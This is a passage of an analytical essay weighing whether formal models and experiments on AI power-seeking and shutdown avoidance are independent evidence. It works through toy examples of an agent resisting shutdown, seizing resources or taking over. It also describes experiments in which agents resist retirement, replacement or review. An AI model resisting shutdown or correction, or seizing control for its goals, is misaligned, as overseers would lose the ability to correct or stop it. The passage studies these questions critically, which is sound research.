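| Fixed objective | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's human who updates the proxy | A robot that optimises each proxy and never interferes with the updates | Reverses for an efficient robot if the updates keep pace |
| Optimal behaviour | Marklund and colleagues' agent with limited capability | A fixed proxy for the true reward | Reverses for a suitable proxy and level of optimisation |
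| MDP | Tarsney's decision trees | Expected utility, fixed utilities and random goals | Survives but weakens, because many options have no ranking by power |
| Separate goals | None drops it; Krakovna and Kramar relax it by using only goals that fit the training | Optimal behaviour, an MDP and interchangeable goals within that set | Survives in situations new to the agent, under their other conditions |

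The alarming results depend less on a standard MDP than on the models' other shared assumptions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and Marklund and colleagues all reach such results without one, so that assumption is probably not responsible for the agreement.

Dropping the assumption of optimal behaviour has opposite effects in two of the models because the modellers replace it with different assumptions. In Marklund and colleagues' model, imperfection makes an agent safer because it keeps the agent close to harmless policies. Turner and Tadepalli's decision rules don't keep the agent close to harmless policies, and a real system's mistakes might not either.

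The results that don't assume a fixed objective differ less from the others than they seem to. Kovarik and colleagues point out that a process for correcting an objective can itself become a target for optimisation. For example, if developers keep training a system on human feedback, the system may in effect be maximising people's long-term approval. The robot in the off-switch game also keeps the same aim, because learning changes only its beliefs.

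Economists have recently built models in which the objective can change. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes two of them. Ely and Szentes (2025) treat AI as software that spreads copies of itself and undergoes natural selection. Chassang (2026) studies whether alignment with human welfare survives in populations of interacting agents. Selection can favour dangerous programs even if no program plans to gain power, because programs that spread become more common. If models like these supported the older conclusions, they would be stronger evidence than another theorem about rearranged rewards.

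No model in the table drops the assumption that goals are separate and interchangeable. Grace's household robot made of reflexes does without it, but the robot is only a verbal example, and nobody has proved a theorem about how such a system behaves. This omission matters because every count of possible goals relies on the assumption.

### Combinations that nobody has tried

Most of these models drop one assumption and keep the others. None drops all five, and some combinations are missing, such as an imperfect agent whose goal came from training, or a robot that can foresee and resist changes to its proxy.

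No model in the table combines preferential gaps with a count of possible goals, although this is easy to try in the lobby. One could give each ending two independent random scores and have the agent prefer one ending to another only if both scores are higher. With three exits, the agent has to accept shutdown only if shutdown has the highest value on both scores, which has probability $1/4 \times 1/4 = 1/16$. It has to use the door if at least one ending behind the door beats shutdown on both scores. Otherwise it may do either.

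| | Has to use the door | Has to accept shutdown | May do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, 3 exits | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Two scores, 3 exits | 48% | 6% | 46% |
| Two scores, 99 exits | 95% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Ten scores, 99 exits | Under 10% | Practically never | Over 90% |

A second score makes the agent much less predictable when there are few exits. But with 99 exits, one of them usually beats shutdown on both scores, so the original result almost fully holds. With ten scores, each exit has less than a one in a thousand chance of beating shutdown on all of them, so even 99 exits rarely give the agent a reason to leave.

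Without the completeness assumption, whether the danger remains therefore depends on how many separate scales the agent uses and how many outcomes it could reach by avoiding shutdown. Gaps in the agent's preferences also allow it to accept shutdown without requiring it to, so a developer would still need some way to make sure that it does.

### Real agents and the ideal limit

Defenders can accept that the models all assume the same kind of agent and argue that the assumption is right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines agency partly by reference to the rational agent of decision theory, but allows that real agents can maximise utility only approximately. Some forum contributors go further and expect any system capable of reshaping the world by itself to look more and more like a maximiser, because any other behaviour would satisfy some of its goals less well.

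Some of the results need only approximate maximisation. Suppose an agent ignores differences in expected utility of less than 0.05. It will still seize power if this raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, but not if it raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.54. Results that rest on large gains will therefore still hold. The theorem that an agent in the Bit Universe burns nearly every bit of a region may not, because burning the last few bits gains it very little.

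The claim that systems will move towards the ideal is harder to defend. Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so it has corrected one inconsistency without getting any closer to having a utility function.

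Grace doesn't claim that this is typical, and she suspects such failures are rarer than real improvements. Her more important point is that any pressure towards coherence has limited strength. Someone would have to measure how fast it changes a particular system, and how coherent a system has to be before it is dangerous. A system could become slightly more coherent every year and never reach that point while people are using it.

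If defenders could show that capable systems approach the ideal, the shared agent would be no more of a problem than conservation of energy is in climate models. But the added confidence would come from that argument rather than from the number of models. In the example at the start of this section, where each model's own assumptions have a 50% chance of holding, adding a hundred models with the same agent would raise the chance that at least one model applies from 58% to 60%. With only the original five models, an argument that raised the probability that the shared assumption about the agent holds from 60% to 90% would raise that chance to 87%.

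### Results that survive with weaker assumptions

Another defence is that researchers have removed several suspicious assumptions and still found danger. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour, and Tarsney dropped the MDP and the discounted sum of rewards. This is useful because neither optimality nor the MDP can now be the only reason for the result.

However, the surviving results have a lot in common. Tarsney calls Turner and colleagues' work the closest precedent for his own and describes close parallels between their definitions. Both papers also treat every rearrangement of values among outcomes alike. Each time the results pass a test that keeps this symmetry, it becomes more plausible that the symmetry is producing them, as well as more plausible that the tendency to seek power is real.

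Tarsney's remarks about agents that dislike seeking power show how much depends on the symmetry. He concedes that if an agent could be arbitrarily averse to some kind of action, nobody could be certain that it would ever take that action. But he suggests that the weaker results may still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think it is more likely to dislike power than to like it.

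For example, suppose an upgrade is worth 0.1 to an agent because it helps the agent achieve its other goals. The agent also likes or dislikes upgrading for its own sake, by an amount equally likely to be anywhere between −0.3 and +0.3. It upgrades unless its dislike is stronger than 0.1, so the chance is 67%. If training shifts the range to between −0.5 and +0.1, the chance falls to 33%. The agent maximises expected utility in both cases, and the upgrade is equally useful. Whether it usually upgrades depends on whether the observer should expect training to have made it dislike upgrading.

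Tarsney also replies that precise probabilities may not matter, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but someone who knew nothing about the agent might also guess 50% for a choice between two options. A probability like that is a reason for caution with or without the theorems. The theorems would be more useful if they could show how likely an agent is to seek power when it may fail and has a lot to lose, which Tarsney leaves to future work.

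### The same agent with different conclusions

If maximising expected utility made danger inevitable, every model with such an agent would be alarming. The off-switch game isn't, and Gallow's maximiser has no general tendency to seek power. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* keeps the agent's objective fixed and studies how market prices affect its incentive to divert installed capacity. In an exploratory exercise that uses language models' estimates for the parameters, the paper finds relatively little diversion. (This is a weak test, since the language models may have learned what they know about AI risk from the same literature.)

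*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises earlier economic work on existential risk for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. It instead analyses such a system's incentives to help or harm them, in the hard case where no outside party could enforce a contract against it. It suggests that economics can predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems just as it predicts that of less intelligent creatures.

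An agent's incentive to take over can depend on how much it discounts the future and what it could produce without people, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent can either take everything people have, worth 10 to it, after which they produce nothing more, or take a share worth 2 every year. If its discount factor is 0.9 per year, the yearly share is worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$, so it leaves people alive and working. If the factor is 0.5, the yearly share is worth only 4, so it takes everything at once. The patient agent would also take over if it could use people's land and machines to produce 3 a year without them, since that would be worth 30.

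The example supports the defenders on one point, which is that the conclusion doesn't follow from expected-utility maximisation alone. It also depends on what the agent wants, how far ahead it looks and whether people are useful to it. Models that differ in these assumptions can lead to different conclusions, even if the agent in each is an expected-utility maximiser.

Models that reach different conclusions are still open to the same doubt about whether real systems compare options by expected utility. If a real system doesn't, the calculation gives it no more reason to spare people than to rob them, and the robot in the off-switch game loses its guaranteed reason to wait for the human. Anyone who dismisses the theorems about power because their agent is unrealistic should apply the same standard to reassuring models with the same agent.

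### Whether experiments are separate evidence

The defenders' best reply is that researchers can observe trained systems. Unlike a correct proof, an experiment can turn out differently depending on what real systems are like. Researchers can observe a language model interfering with its own shutdown without assuming that it has a utility function. The experiments so far give the idealised agent only mixed support, but they do test it, because their results could count against it.

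They aren't completely separate from the toy models, because researchers often use the models to decide what to look for. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent working for an organisation learns of a decision by email. Depending on the version, the organisation retires and replaces the agent, adopts a direction opposed to the agent's goal, requires a reviewer to approve its actions, replaces its plan with somebody else's, or takes away some of its tools. The researchers run every version with eight different goals, assigning each in a single sentence of the system prompt. One goal is to speed up the deployment of AI as much as possible.

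Everything else in a scenario stays the same, so the comparison between decisions is fair. But the design, like the theorems, assumes that an experimenter can replace an agent's goal without changing the rest of the agent. The list of things the agent might resist also closely resembles the list of instrumental goals. An experiment like this can show that a system doesn't resist, but it can easily miss dangers that nobody thought to list.

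If the agent resisted retirement under all eight goals, this would fit the theory that survival is useful for almost any goal. But it would fit equally well if the agent had learned in training to resist retirement regardless of the goal in its prompt. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling the agent that its successor will pursue the same goal more effectively. An agent that wanted to survive only for the sake of its goal should then stop resisting.

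A language model may also resist shutdown because it is imitating stories about dangerous AI. The resistance would be just as real, but it wouldn't confirm the theorems' explanation.

Some defenders say that the arguments concern only far more capable future systems, so good behaviour from today's models is no evidence against the arguments. If so, bad behaviour from today's models can't be strong evidence for them either. Someone who counts models' attempts to avoid shutdown as evidence for the arguments also has to count the cases where models accept shutdown as evidence against them.

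### Assumptions that make the mathematics possible

One innocent reason modellers use the same assumptions is that they often can't prove anything without them. Kovarik and colleagues, who give this problem unusual attention, describe imaginary worlds that each lack one of the features an informative model of extinction needs, to show that none of the features is redundant. Even with a feature missing, none of these worlds is simple enough to solve. Simple MDPs can be solved, which is a good reason to use them.

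Models that share an assumption for an innocent reason are still not independent. Suppose five teams measure the temperature of a river with the same brand of thermometer because it is the only one they can afford. If that brand reads two degrees too high, all five measurements will be two degrees too high, however honest the teams are.

If modellers chose their assumptions because these were easy to work with, then the models don't agree because modellers wanted an alarming answer. The modellers could have found that the agent was harmless. The models' agreement then gives some support to the claim that maximisers in simple worlds tend to be dangerous, but not to the claim that real systems are maximisers.

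Even that support is limited, because the conclusion came before the theorems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to formalise Omohundro's drives. Tarsney writes that something about the idea seemed importantly right to him, and that he wanted to make the idea precise. Modellers with this aim may keep working on a model until it gives the expected result, and may be slower to publish one that doesn't. But Tarsney also published a proof that power can't rank many of an agent's options, and he says he isn't sure how much weight to give the larger argument for catastrophe.

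The preference for solvable models could also bias the results, because simple worlds leave out things that affect the risk. They usually contain no police, competitors or engineers who could stop the agent, which makes danger look more likely. They also leave out any ways of escaping control that the modeller didn't think of, which makes danger look less likely. Nobody knows which omission has the larger effect, so nobody knows whether to raise or lower the estimate of risk to correct for the bias.
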